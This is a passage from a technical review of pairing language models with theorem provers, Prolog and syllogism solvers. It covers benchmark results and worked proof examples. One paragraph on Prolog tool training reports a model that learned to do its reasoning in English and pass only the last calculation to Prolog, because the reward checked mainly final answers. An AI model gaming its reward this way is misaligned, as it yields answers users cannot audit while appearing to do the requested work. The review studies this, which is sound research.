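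ToG searches stored facts, so when it reaches the Minnesota Vikings, a user can look up every triple on the path. XoG and GraSP give up this ability to check every step. A link that XoG recovers is a likely guess, much like a soft match in a neural theorem prover, and GraSP's vectors don't correspond to particular facts. Under Hits@1, an answer counts as right whether or not the links behind it are true.

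## Checking proposed steps with a theorem prover

NELLIE and NLProofS rely on learned models to judge whether a step follows, and those models sometimes accept faulty steps. A theorem prover avoids this mistake because it derives conclusions only by fixed rules of logic. But it works on formulas, and the problems in this literature are mostly in English, so a language model has to translate them first. In the first systems of this kind, the language model only translated, and the prover did all the reasoning.

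### Translating the whole problem

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to rewrite each problem as formulas, then passed them to a solver. The solver was a rule engine for ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and the theorem prover Prover9 for problems in first-order logic. First-order logic can express more than Prolog's if-then rules, including "some", "not" and "either ... or". If the formulas would not run, Logic-LM used chain-of-thought instead. An optional stage sent the solver's error message back to the model so it could revise the formulas.

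*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses Prover9 throughout. The model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 runs on every translation, and LINC returns the most common answer.

Both teams tested their systems on FOLIO, a set of expert-written questions in natural wording, to be answered true, false or uncertain. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored 78.9% on FOLIO against 70.6% for chain-of-thought, while LINC scored 72.5% against 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On ProofWriter, whose templated sentences are easier to translate, LINC reached 98.3%, 26 points ahead of chain-of-thought. But translation does not always help, even on templated text. On PrOntoQA, Logic-LM with GPT-4 scored 83.2%, against 98.8% for chain-of-thought.

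Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then draw the conclusion without the prover. This did no better than asking for the answer directly, so LINC's gain on ProofWriter came from the prover, not from writing formulas.

### How one bad formula spoils a proof

In one of Olausson and colleagues' examples, the question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The two premises and their translations are:

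```
When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge.
    for all x, y:  Person(x) and Reads(x, y) and Book(y)  →  Gains(x, Knowledge)

Harry read the book "Walden".
    Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The first formula applies only to people, but the second does not specify that Harry is a person. It also omits the sentence's statement that *Walden* is a book. Prover9 therefore returns "uncertain", whereas a reader would answer "true".

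A wrong formula can be worse than a missing one. In a problem about five golfers, GPT-4 numbered the places from 1 for first to 5 for last, then translated "Dan finished above Eve" as Dan > Eve. Dan was second, so the solver had to put Eve first, though she had finished third. The formulas were well formed and the solver reported no error, so Logic-LM's revision stage had no error message to work from.

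The FOLIO results show this limit too. Revision raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the questions whose translations ran stayed at about 80%. On AR-LSAT, a set of law school admission questions, only 32.6% of translations ran before revision.

*Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the solver to compare alternative translations. Its system, CLOVER, breaks a sentence into its simplest clause and the parts that depend on it, then translates progressively longer versions until it reaches the full sentence. In one example, a company's Sales division "is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days". GPT-4o translated the first half correctly, but its formula for the second half was true of every possible schedule, so it didn't rule out tours on other days.

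CLOVER samples several translations and uses a solver to group the logically equivalent ones. It can then choose the largest group. Because a model may repeat the same mistake, CLOVER can instead look for a situation in which one formula is true and another is false, and ask the model whether the sentence allows it. For the Sales sentence, one such situation would be tours on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday. The faulty formula permits that schedule but the sentence does not, so CLOVER would discard the formula.

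### Hybrid Reasoning: a separate check for each step

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) let the language model reason first and use the prover to check its work. Their system, Hybrid Reasoning, first has the model write a proof tree and give a verdict of true, false or uncertain. Each step in the tree lists the premises or earlier steps it relies on. The system then translates each step separately, together with the sentences it cites, and Prover9 tries to prove the step from them. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover then tries to answer the whole question using the original premises and the steps that passed.

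One ProofWriter problem has 14 premises and asks whether Bob is green. These are the ones that matter:

```
Bob is cold.
Bob is red.
If someone is cold then they are smart.
Smart people are furry.
Furry, red people are big.
Big people are kind.
If someone is kind and big then they are not green.
```

1. The model, Grok 4.3, proposes one step, that Bob is smart, and cites the first and third sentences. It then stops, sees no connection between Bob and being green, and answers "uncertain".
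2. The system translates the two cited sentences and the claim. Prover9 proves Smart(bob) from Cold(bob) and the rule about cold people, so the step passes.
3. Because the verdict is "uncertain", the system translates all the premises and adds the checked step. Prover9 tries to prove that Bob is green and fails.
4. Prover9 then tries to prove that Bob is not green. Bob is smart and therefore furry. He is furry and red and therefore big, and big people are kind. Since he is kind and big, he is not green. The system changes the answer to "false", which is correct.

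The checked step was not needed here, because the prover could derive it again from the premises. If Grok had answered "true" or "false" in the first stage, the system would have kept that answer whatever the checks showed.

This early stop was typical. Across the three test sets with an "uncertain" label, the prover accepted 93% of the models' steps. Wrong verdicts on questions with a definite answer were nearly always "uncertain". On the longest problems, proof trees that ended in "uncertain" averaged 4.9 steps, while those that reached the right answer averaged 8.7. The 2022 models that Saparov and He tested also wrote valid individual steps but tended to follow the wrong branch, whereas these models mostly stopped too soon.

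### What the checks add to accuracy

Canoğlu and Qara tested five models, most of them small and cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used FOLIO, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and ProverQA. For ProverQA, a language model wrote the text and a symbolic prover confirmed the labels. Its hard questions need six to nine steps and have about 18 premises each. The table gives mean accuracy over the five models.

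| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 182 | 210 | 225 | 200 |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.9% | 65.0% | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| Logic-LM | 83.1% | 73.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| LINC | 78.0% | 64.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| CLOVER | 76.0% | 72.6% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| Whole-problem translation | 77.5% | 71.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Hybrid Reasoning, first verdict only | 82.3% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 99.9% |
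| Hybrid Reasoning | 88.4% | 78.8% | 96.8% | 100% |

Hybrid Reasoning leads Logic-LM by about five points on the two harder test sets, FOLIO and ProverQA. On ProofWriter it is 0.4 points behind whole-problem translation, about one question per model. The test sets are small, so each five-point lead amounts to about ten questions. These leads are statistically significant when averaged over the models, but the evidence for individual models is weak. Hybrid Reasoning beat Logic-LM with every model on both harder sets, but only one of those ten leads, GPT-5 Nano's on FOLIO, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

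The prover changed 378 of 4,085 verdicts. Of these changes, 326 corrected a wrong answer, 19 made a right answer wrong, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Most of the gain comes from the second attempt itself, not from the checked steps. When Canoğlu and Qara gave the prover only the original premises in the last stage, accuracy was 86.9% on FOLIO and 77.0% on ProverQA. Adding the checked steps raised accuracy by 1.5 and 1.8 points, but lowered it by 0.6 on ProofWriter. The models' reasoning and the prover both fail mainly by returning "uncertain", often on different questions, so each can answer questions that the other leaves uncertain.

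The checks matter more as a filter on proposed steps. When the prover received every proposed step, including those that failed the checks, harmful changes rose from 19 to 89 and accuracy on ProofWriter fell to 93.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose steps failed most often, accounted for much of the loss.

The checks also help predict whether the model's first answer is right. On ProofWriter, that answer was right 91.3% of the time when every step in the tree passed and 65.5% when only some did. The gap was smaller on FOLIO (87.4% and 78.5%) and ProverQA (65.3% and 57.1%).

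This takes more computation than a single translation. The models proposed an average of 4.4 steps per question on the three test sets with an "uncertain" label, and each step needs its own translation and prover run.

### Errors that survive the prover

Contradictory premises caused most of the harmful changes. In first-order logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one mistranslation can make every statement provable. In one ProverQA problem, everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. In the dataset, this "or" means one or the other but not both, but the system translated it in the ordinary logical sense, which includes both. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, so the translated rule implied that she can express herself, which contradicts another premise. The system first has Prover9 try to prove the statement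 in question, here that Michelle is creative. The contradiction made that provable, so the system answered "true" when the right answer was "false".

Contradictions like this caused 41 of the 52 changes to a wrong answer. They also caused 28 changes to a right one, because the answer happened to be "true". Refusing to change a verdict when the premises contradict each other would raise the share of correct changes on ProverQA from 78.4% to 96.4%, but it would lower accuracy there by 1.5 points, so about that much of the 78.8% accuracy is due to luck.

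Each check also covers only one step, so a step can pass while relying on an earlier step that failed. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted steps relied on a failed step. In one problem, the model used a rule about restaurants to infer that Subway has a rating above 9. The prover rejected this step because the premises don't include the fact that Subway is a restaurant, but it accepted the next three steps, which depended on the rejected one. The last stage then uses such steps as premises, although nobody has proved them from the original text.

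The system does not correct the model's confident wrong answers, even when the prover rejects a step. One FOLIO question asks whether Beijing is in southern China, given that it is in northern China. The model answered "false", but the official answer is "uncertain". Prover9 rejected the step from "northern" to "not southern" because no premise says that the two exclude each other, but the system still kept "false". In 58 of the 83 confident errors on the three test sets that include an "uncertain" label, the model had either never made the final link to the conclusion or made one that failed its check.

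Letting the prover overrule confident answers did not help. It overturned 13 of 2,500, but seven of those had been right, and only three of the changes produced a correct answer. This is because the prover overturns an answer only by proving the opposite, and in the Beijing case there is no opposite to prove. Withdrawing answers whose last step failed might catch more of these errors, but Canoğlu and Qara did not test this.

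### Prolog as a tool for the model

A model can also write a program and run it instead of working out the result in its own text. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet set criteria. The best version trained this way sampled up to 20 programs per problem, stopped at the first one that returned a number, and solved 89.9% of 375 held-out problems. The best version trained to copy reference programs solved 79.2%.

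However, its programs did little of the reasoning. Only 1.6% of them both defined a relation of their own and contained an arithmetic constraint, the minimum Mellgren and colleagues required of a genuine Prolog solution. The model had learned to solve the problem in English and leave only the last calculation to Prolog, which was the easiest way to earn a reward that mainly checked the final answer. A user who reads such a program can't verify how the model reached its answer.

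Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can audit. A prompt that required the model to declare every number as a named fact raised the share of structured programs to 94.7%, but accuracy fell to 66.9%. A much better compromise in their results combined a prompt that has the model review its reasoning with a reward that also counts program structure. It reached 87.7% accuracy, and 91.5% of its programs were structured. Its accuracy was about two points, or eight problems out of 375, below that of the best version. The gap is larger with a single attempt, where this version scored 72.0% and the best one 85.3%. The structural test is also easy to pass, so passing it doesn't prove that the program contains the whole argument.

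Larger models can write Prolog without special training. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) built a server that lets a model load a program, run queries, inspect a failed proof and replace a faulty rule. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. They compared models using the server with the same or related models reasoning in text, on a set of synthetic problems called PARARULE-Plus that is similar to ProofWriter's.

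| System | Accuracy, 400 questions | Tokens | Seconds | Accuracy, 200 hard questions | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 98.8% | 849 | 3.6 | not tested | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 100% | 957 | 4.6 | 95% | 1,345 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Prolog | 100% | 1,426 | 5.1 | 100% | 1,548 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 76.2% | 655 | 1.0 | not tested | | |
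| o4-mini, reasoning | 99.8% | 1,548 | 11.3 | 94% | 2,070 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with Prolog | 100% | 1,189 | 4.2 | 99% | 1,192 | 3.1 |

On the general sample, Prolog made Claude use more tokens but otherwise made little difference. It helped GPT-4.1 a great deal, and GPT-4.1 with Prolog was faster and cheaper than o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

The hard questions depend on an unusual convention for negation. In this dataset, "not dull" in a rule's condition holds for Charlie if the initial facts don't list him as dull, even if other rules imply that he is. Ordinary Prolog would apply those rules first. Every system's prompt included an explanation of the convention, but the reasoning models sometimes reverted to the usual reading. Once the convention is written into the program, the interpreter applies it every time.

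This test favours Prolog in two ways. The prompt showed the model how to encode the convention, which removed the hardest part of the translation. Also, the correct answer to all 200 hard questions is "false", so a system that always answered "false" would score 100%. Every translation ran on the first attempt, and the model barely used the server's tools for finding and repairing faults.

### Controlling which facts reach the solver

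Even a perfect solver can prove something false from a fact that the model misread or made up. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the model may add to the solver's premises, mainly by forbidding any fact that a rule could conclude. In the family knowledge base, the model could write facts about fathers and mothers but not about parents or grandfathers, which the solver has to derive. The model therefore can't prove that Homer is Bart's grandfather by adding that claim as a premise, although it could still add a false claim about fathers.

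CPUNeSy also reads each problem twice and answers only if both readings give the same result. In some tests, another model call rechecks the facts behind an answer against the source text.

On 240 legal questions that need two to four steps, the best method without a solver scored 87.9% and Logic-LM 83.3%. A solver that worked from a single reading scored 98.8%, and the version with the restriction and two readings scored 97.1%, with refusals counted as errors. That version answered 233 questions, all correctly, and declined seven. The solver alone got four more questions right, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the solver. During these runs, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues enforced it with a program later, when they replayed the recorded answers.

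The source check had a clearer effect on ContractNLI, a test about what contracts say. With the DeepSeek model, 252 wrong answers remained after the comparison of the two readings. The check removed 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With the Seed model, it removed eight of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, or nearly two correct answers for each wrong one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

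Contracts are also much harder to translate as a whole. In the same experiments, Logic-LM answered none of the ContractNLI questions correctly with either model, and LINC scored 16.0% with Seed and 0.2% with DeepSeek, while chain-of-thought scored about 80% with both. Refusals count as errors, so formulas that failed to run probably explain part of the gap.

Repeating the reading doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake both times. Li and colleagues tested five models on the legal questions. With three of them, CPUNeSy matched or beat the better of the two methods without a solver. With DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, whose two readings tended to contain the same errors, it scored 7.9 points lower.

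## A syllogism prover that a language model speeds up

Many of the errors in the previous section arose when a model translated free English into logic. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) avoids that problem by allowing only four forms of sentence, which a simple program can turn into formulas. Its language models only suggest where a symbolic prover should search first, and the prover does all the reasoning.

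### Four sentence forms and one proof

The logic is the syllogistic, which goes back to Aristotle. Its sentences take these forms:

- All a are b.
- No a are b.
- Some a are b.
- Some a are not b.

Each letter, or term, stands for a non-empty set of things. Exactly one of "All a are b" and "Some a are not b" is true, and the same goes for "No a are b" and "Some a are b". A classical syllogism has two premises, but here a proof can use any number, because sentences with "all" form chains.

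One of the example knowledge bases has eight sentences. The words are invented, so a model can't rely on facts about real things.

```
All preac are verde.        All ondy are ramer.
All verde are usni.         No usni are ramer.
All goed are itil.          Some preac are goed.
All entpi are ondy.         Some usni are not preac.
```

The hypothesis "Some usni are itil", for example, follows from four of the sentences. Something is both preac and goed. Because it is preac, it is verde and therefore usni, and because it is goed, it is itil.

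The prover has four rules for deriving a statement directly:

- All a are c if all a are b and all b are c.
- No a are c if all a are b and no b are c.
- No a are b if no b are a.
- Some a are b if all b are a.

None of these rules can use a "some" sentence as a premise, so the prover needs a proof by contradiction:

1. Assume the opposite of the hypothesis, "No usni are itil".
2. All preac are verde and all verde are usni, so all preac are usni.
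3. No preac are itil, then, and no itil are preac.
4. All goed are itil, so no goed are preac, and no preac are goed.
5. The knowledge base contains "Some preac are goed". The assumption is therefore false, and some usni are itil.

With proof by contradiction, the rules are sound and complete.

### Where the search goes

The prover works backward from the goal, as Prolog does. To prove "All preac are usni", it has to find a term that links the two, and it tries candidates in no fixed order. Proof by contradiction takes more searching because the prover has no particular contradiction to aim for. With eight terms there are 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 possible statements about two different terms, and the prover may have to test each against its opposite, with a new search each time. It stores successes and failures for reuse.

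The knowledge bases in the experiments have about 40 premises each. On average, 1,333 statements follow from each knowledge base, and 911 of these need a proof by contradiction.

### Two suggestions and a fallback

Two fine-tuned language models receive the whole knowledge base and the hypothesis as text. One does premise selection, which means listing the premises that the proof needs. The other names a statement that leads to a contradiction. For the example above, ideal outputs would be the four premises and "No preac are goed". The prover then proceeds as follows:

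1. It moves the suggested contradiction to the front of its list.
2. It searches for a proof using only the suggested premises.
3. If it finds none, it starts again with the full knowledge base.

The models run once, before the search starts, whereas DeepProofLog's network rates every step. The fallback keeps the system complete: if the premise model leaves out a sentence the proof needs, the first search fails, but the second can still find the proof. A bad contradiction changes only the order of the search. RouterKGQA also searches when its model's path fails, but it can accept a wrong path, while this prover stops early only when it has a complete proof.

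### How good the suggestions are

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model from the same family as NELLIE's generator, and the larger GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI. They generated 30 knowledge bases for training, rewrote each with ten sets of invented words and three orders of premises, and tested the models on new knowledge bases. To test the models on unfamiliar chain lengths, they also trained versions without the five shortest or the five longest lengths for each type of syllogism. A list of premises counts as correct only if it contains exactly those the proof needs.

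| Training and test | Premises, FLAN-T5 | Premises, GPT-4o-mini | Contradiction, FLAN-T5 | Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all lengths, tested on all | 94% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Trained on all lengths, tested on short chains | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained on all lengths, tested on long chains | 79% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Trained without short chains, tested on them | 84% | 76% | 67% | 85% |
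| Trained without long chains, tested on them | 80% | 82% | 71% | 86% |

Models struggle with long chains whether or not the training data included them. They handle short chains easily after training on them, but without that training, premise selection accuracy drops by 15 points for FLAN-T5 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini. The drop is steepest for the pattern "some a are not d, all a are b, and all c are d, so some b are not c". On short versions of this pattern, GPT-4o-mini selected the right premises 91% of the time with full training and 20% when the training data left out short examples.

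Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models can extend a pattern but can't reliably break it into its parts. But part of the drop came simply from unnecessary premises. GPT-4o-mini often listed all the right premises and about five extra ones, as if it had learned that answers are long. The extra premises are harmless to the prover, and counting these lists as correct raises GPT-4o-mini's score on unfamiliar short chains from 76% to 85%, and FLAN-T5's from 84% to 86%.

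Invented premises are a more serious error. Among the wrong lists without surplus premises, between 65% and 82% included a sentence that wasn't in the knowledge base, depending on the model and its training. Most of these sentences used real terms in a false combination. The models seem to confuse syllogisms whose conclusions have the same form. For example, "Some b are c" follows if all a are b and all a are c, but it can also follow from a "some" premise, as in the example about usni and itil. A model that picks the wrong pattern may make up the "some" premise to complete it.

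An invented premise could make the system unsound, because the prover derives conclusions from whatever premises it receives. Suppose the model lists "All goed are itil", which is in the knowledge base, and "All itil are ondy", which isn't. The prover would then derive "All goed are ondy", which doesn't follow from the knowledge base. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues define the suggested set as a subset of the knowledge base, which would exclude invented premises, but their published pseudocode has no step that removes them. A program can do this by looking up each suggested premise in the knowledge base. The speed tests would not have exposed the problem, since they used only hypotheses that do follow from the knowledge base.

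### Steps saved, and two ways to average them

To test speed, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues sampled just over 2,000 provable hypotheses, half with shorter chains and half with longer ones, and ran each five times. They counted steps, where a step is one call to the prover's main recursive function. The prover took about 500,000 steps without a language model and about 250 with models trained on chains of all lengths. With models trained without short chains, it took about 500 steps using GPT-4o-mini and about 1,300 using FLAN-T5.

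These figures are geometric means, computed by averaging the logarithms of the step counts and converting the result back. A search that takes a thousand times as many steps as another therefore adds only 3 more to the sum of base-10 logarithms. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it describes a typical query well when step counts vary widely. It is a poor measure of total computation because it reduces the influence of the few longest searches.

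Suppose 94% of queries take 250 steps and the other 6% fall back to a search of 500,000 steps. The two averages are:

geometric mean = 10^(0.94 × 2.4 + 0.06 × 5.7) ≈ 400 steps

ordinary average = 0.94 × 250 + 0.06 × 500,000 ≈ 30,000 steps

The models make the prover over 1,000 times faster by the geometric mean, but about 17 times faster by the ordinary average. Nearly all the remaining work is in the fallbacks. The University of Washington course slide *Comparing and summarizing benchmark performance* recommends the ordinary average for execution times, since the faster computer is the one that finishes the same set of programs in less time.

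The total running times for the experiment, which add up all the searches, show how much this matters.

| Help for the prover | Geometric mean of steps | Total time, five runs | Fewer steps | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 117.1 hours | | |
| GPT-4o-mini, all lengths | 250 | 2.6 hours | 2,000 times | 45 times |
| FLAN-T5, all lengths | 250 | 3.2 hours | 2,000 times | 37 times |
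| GPT-4o-mini, no short chains | 500 | 4.3 hours | 1,000 times | 27 times |
| FLAN-T5, no short chains | 1,300 | 28.9 hours | 400 times | 4 times |

Some of the gap between the last two columns may be a fixed overhead for each proof, but that can't explain the last row, where the prover took nine times as long as with the fully trained FLAN-T5. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues describe the hybrid as robust to weaker models because the number of steps rose only slightly. However, the weaker FLAN-T5 lost most of the benefit in running time, probably because of the contradictions it chose. With surplus premises allowed, it selected premises about as well as GPT-4o-mini, but it named the right contradiction only 67% of the time, compared with 85%.

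Good models still save a lot of time. Averaged over roughly 10,000 searches (five runs of about 2,000 proofs), the unaided prover took about 40 seconds per proof and the best hybrid about one second. However, these times exclude the language models' predictions, which were made in advance because live requests to GPT-4o-mini would have been impractical at this scale. Each query needs two model calls. If each call took one second, about as long as GPT-4.1's direct answers in the Prolog experiments, the best hybrid would take around three seconds per proof. Fine-tuning the GPT models also cost about $3,100.

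These figures cover only hypotheses that follow from the knowledge base. For other hypotheses, the restricted search should fail, and the prover then has to exhaust the full search, so the models save nothing. A user can sometimes avoid this by asking about the opposite statement, which may be provable. If neither statement follows, the prover has to exhaust the full search for both.

### The cost of a standard method

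The unaided prover is a weak baseline. A knowledge base of 40 premises mentions at most 80 terms, so there are at most 4 × 80 × 80 = 25,600 different statements. The prover may need to test each one with and without the opposite of the hypothesis as an extra premise, for a total of 51,200 cases. In a search of 500,000 steps, about nine in ten steps must therefore repeat an earlier one. Stored results make many of these repeats quick, but they still count as steps.

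Syllogisms don't need this kind of search. In *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*, Pratt-Hartmann and Moss (2008) prove that deciding whether a syllogistic conclusion follows is about as hard as deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, which takes polynomial time. Their logic allows empty sets, but adding the premise "Some a are a" for every term rules them out.

Their proof suggests a simple method. A program adds the opposite of the hypothesis to the premises, then takes each "some" sentence in turn and marks every term that must apply to the individuals it describes. The hypothesis follows if a "no" sentence connects two marked terms, or if b is marked when the program starts from "Some a are not b". To test the hypothesis "Some usni are itil", the program adds "No usni are itil". Starting from "Some preac are goed", it marks preac, verde, usni, goed and itil.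 The added sentence connects usni and itil, so the hypothesis follows.

With 40 premises and the added sentence, the test starts from at most 41 "some" sentences and 80 terms. Each start requires looking at no more than 41 sentences, so the whole test takes at most 121 × 41 ≈ 5,000 lookups, or about a millisecond on an ordinary computer. It can also show that a hypothesis doesn't follow, within the same number of lookups. Lookups aren't directly comparable with the prover's steps, but the test is clearly faster, since even the best hybrid takes about a second per proof, not counting the time its language models take.

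Vargas Guzmán and colleagues chose this logic because it is tractable, and built a basic prover to measure the effect of the language model's suggestions. Their experiment shows that such suggestions can greatly shorten a badly organised search, but not that proving syllogisms requires them.

Some small additions to the logic make reasoning much harder. According to Pratt-Hartmann and Moss, sentences with verbs, such as "Every artist hates some beekeeper", are no harder than ordinary syllogisms. Allowing relative clauses in the subject, as in "Everything which kills a man kills an animal", makes the problem co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. If negated nouns such as "non-artist" can appear alongside verbs, the problem provably takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Syllogistic with Unity* (2011) shows that with counting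 phrases such as "at most one", checking whether a set of sentences is consistent becomes NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known for that problem either.

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues plan to extend their system to richer logics. Good suggestions from the models would help more there, because even the standard methods are slow. The fallback would also be slower, so the ordinary average would depend even more on how often the models miss a premise.

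## Reasoning models that derive the answer in their own text

The syllogism prover uses language models only for suggestions, and a program carries out the proof. By contrast, reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long derivation before they answer. Without tools, they propose each step, check it and choose what to try next in their own text. A user can give such a model a Prolog interpreter, but tests without one show how much of a proof the model can complete alone.

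### Valid steps on the wrong branch

In Saparov and He's tests, InstructGPT's weakness was choosing which branch to follow. About 93% of its steps were strictly valid, even in five-step problems with invented concepts. The longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Prompts with worked examples of depth-first search, including recoveries from wrong turns, didn't change this pattern.

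The model did much better when the concepts were real and the statements true, because it could skip steps using what it already knew. When the concepts were invented and the premises were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needs, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance.

A model can therefore fail to complete a proof by choosing the wrong step. It can also fail by losing track of a long derivation, and testing for this separately requires problems that allow only one possible step at each point.

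### PROLONG: long proofs without a choice of rules

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, introduced such a test. PROLONG consists of 2,400 yes-or-no problems written as Prolog programs, which avoids the ambiguity of English. The programs use meaningless names, but a small readable version looks roughly like this:

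```
mayAccess(E, S)       if  approved(S, E) and trained(E)
approved(S, E)        if  authorised(S) and verified(E)
verified(E)           if  backgroundChecked(E)
backgroundChecked(E)  if  identityConfirmed(E)

authorised(Payroll)
authorised(HRPortal)
trained(Alice)
identityConfirmed(Alice)
```

The model has to decide whether the program proves mayAccess(Alice, HRPortal). The program does prove it, with four rules and three facts. Every predicate (the name of a relation or property) has at most one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules or go back and try another. It still has to prove every condition and keep the names in the right places. The first rule, for example, swaps its two arguments.

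Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query. To make the unprovable query, the generator copies the facts with new names and then changes one name in one fact. For example, if the copied facts were about Ben but included identityConfirmed(Carl) instead of identityConfirmed(Ben), the proof for Ben would fail at its last step. There are 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22.

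Depth here means the length of the longest chain of rules. This is much smaller than the number of steps in a proof, because many rules have two or more conditions and each condition needs its own proof. Since the generator gives every condition a new predicate, the number of predicates in a program equals the number of steps in the proof. The table gives medians, and the times are for provable queries.

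| Depth | Proof steps | Length of the problem in tokens | Time for SWI-Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 351 | 0.03 s |
| 10 | 229 | 2,543 | 0.05 s |
| 16 | 1,557 | 17,059 | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 4,255 | 45,870 | 0.34 s |
| 22 | 5,604 | 62,071 | 0.42 s |

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models without tools on Prolog programs. SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog system, runs even the largest of these programs in about half a second. All eight models were almost perfect at shallow depths, but most were close to 50%, the level of guessing, beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

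These results look less poor when measured in steps. The proofs that GPT-5.5 still handled well at depth 16 have more than 1,500 steps, compared with about five in Saparov and He's test sets. But a Prolog program gets all of them right with almost no computation.

### Why the answers drift towards "unprovable"

The models erred mostly by rejecting provable queries. As the programs grew, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered that the query had no proof, as did GPT-5.5 to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two.

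Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up. Missed facts could produce the same drift, because a model must find all of about 3,200 facts to accept a query at depth 22, while one failed lookup is enough to reject it. If a model overlooks one fact in a thousand, it will wrongly reject about 12% of provable queries at depth 10 and 96% at depth 22.

The models' explanations fit this account. When GPT-5.5 rejected a provable query at depth 22, its summary usually began the derivation correctly and then listed as missing a fact or rule that the program contained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning had the same fault. Correct rejections were often poorly justified too. In 34 of its 84 correct rejections, GPT-5.5 named the fact that the generator had altered. In 21 it blamed something provable, and in the rest it gave a vague reason or none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the altered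 fact in only 11% of its correct rejections. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because OpenAI publishes only summaries of its reasoning, which can leave out the real reason. GPT-5.5 also classified the explanations, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked a tenth of its classifications by hand.

Four of the models wrote too little to spell out the long proofs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues limited most models' output to 64,000 tokens and the Qwen models' to 82,000, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged under 20,000 at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per proof step. A statement in these programs takes about seven tokens, so just copying out the rules and facts that the proof uses would take some 40,000. These models must have skipped most of the steps, worked through them without writing them down, or stopped early at a fact they believed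 was missing.

The limit therefore did not stop these four models, but it would leave little room for one that did write everything out. The two Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, wrote more as depth increased and often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, where the whole program is only about 2,500 tokens long.

### Separating depth from length

Deeper programs are also longer (the correlation is 0.97), so the main results can't show whether depth or length causes the errors. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked four open models questions of different depths about each one. In the example above, a shallower question would be whether Alice has passed her background check.

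| Depth of the question | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Tokens in the program | Accuracy, program of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 133 | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 197 | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 351 | 77% |
| 6 | 90% | 690 | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 1,329 | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 2,543 | 68% |

A question of depth 0 only requires checking whether one fact is in the program. Lengthening the program from 133 to about 2,600 tokens lowered accuracy on this lookup by 14 points. With length held fixed, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points. Length and depth also had effects of similar size in a regression on the same data.

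The test covers only a small part of PROLONG's range, since the test's programs are about one twenty-fourth as long as PROLONG's at depth 22. It also leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and one of its four models, Qwen3.5-4B, is small. Depth is still partly a proxy for the number of steps, because a deeper question usually has more conditions to prove as well as a longer chain.

### Shorter proofs in English

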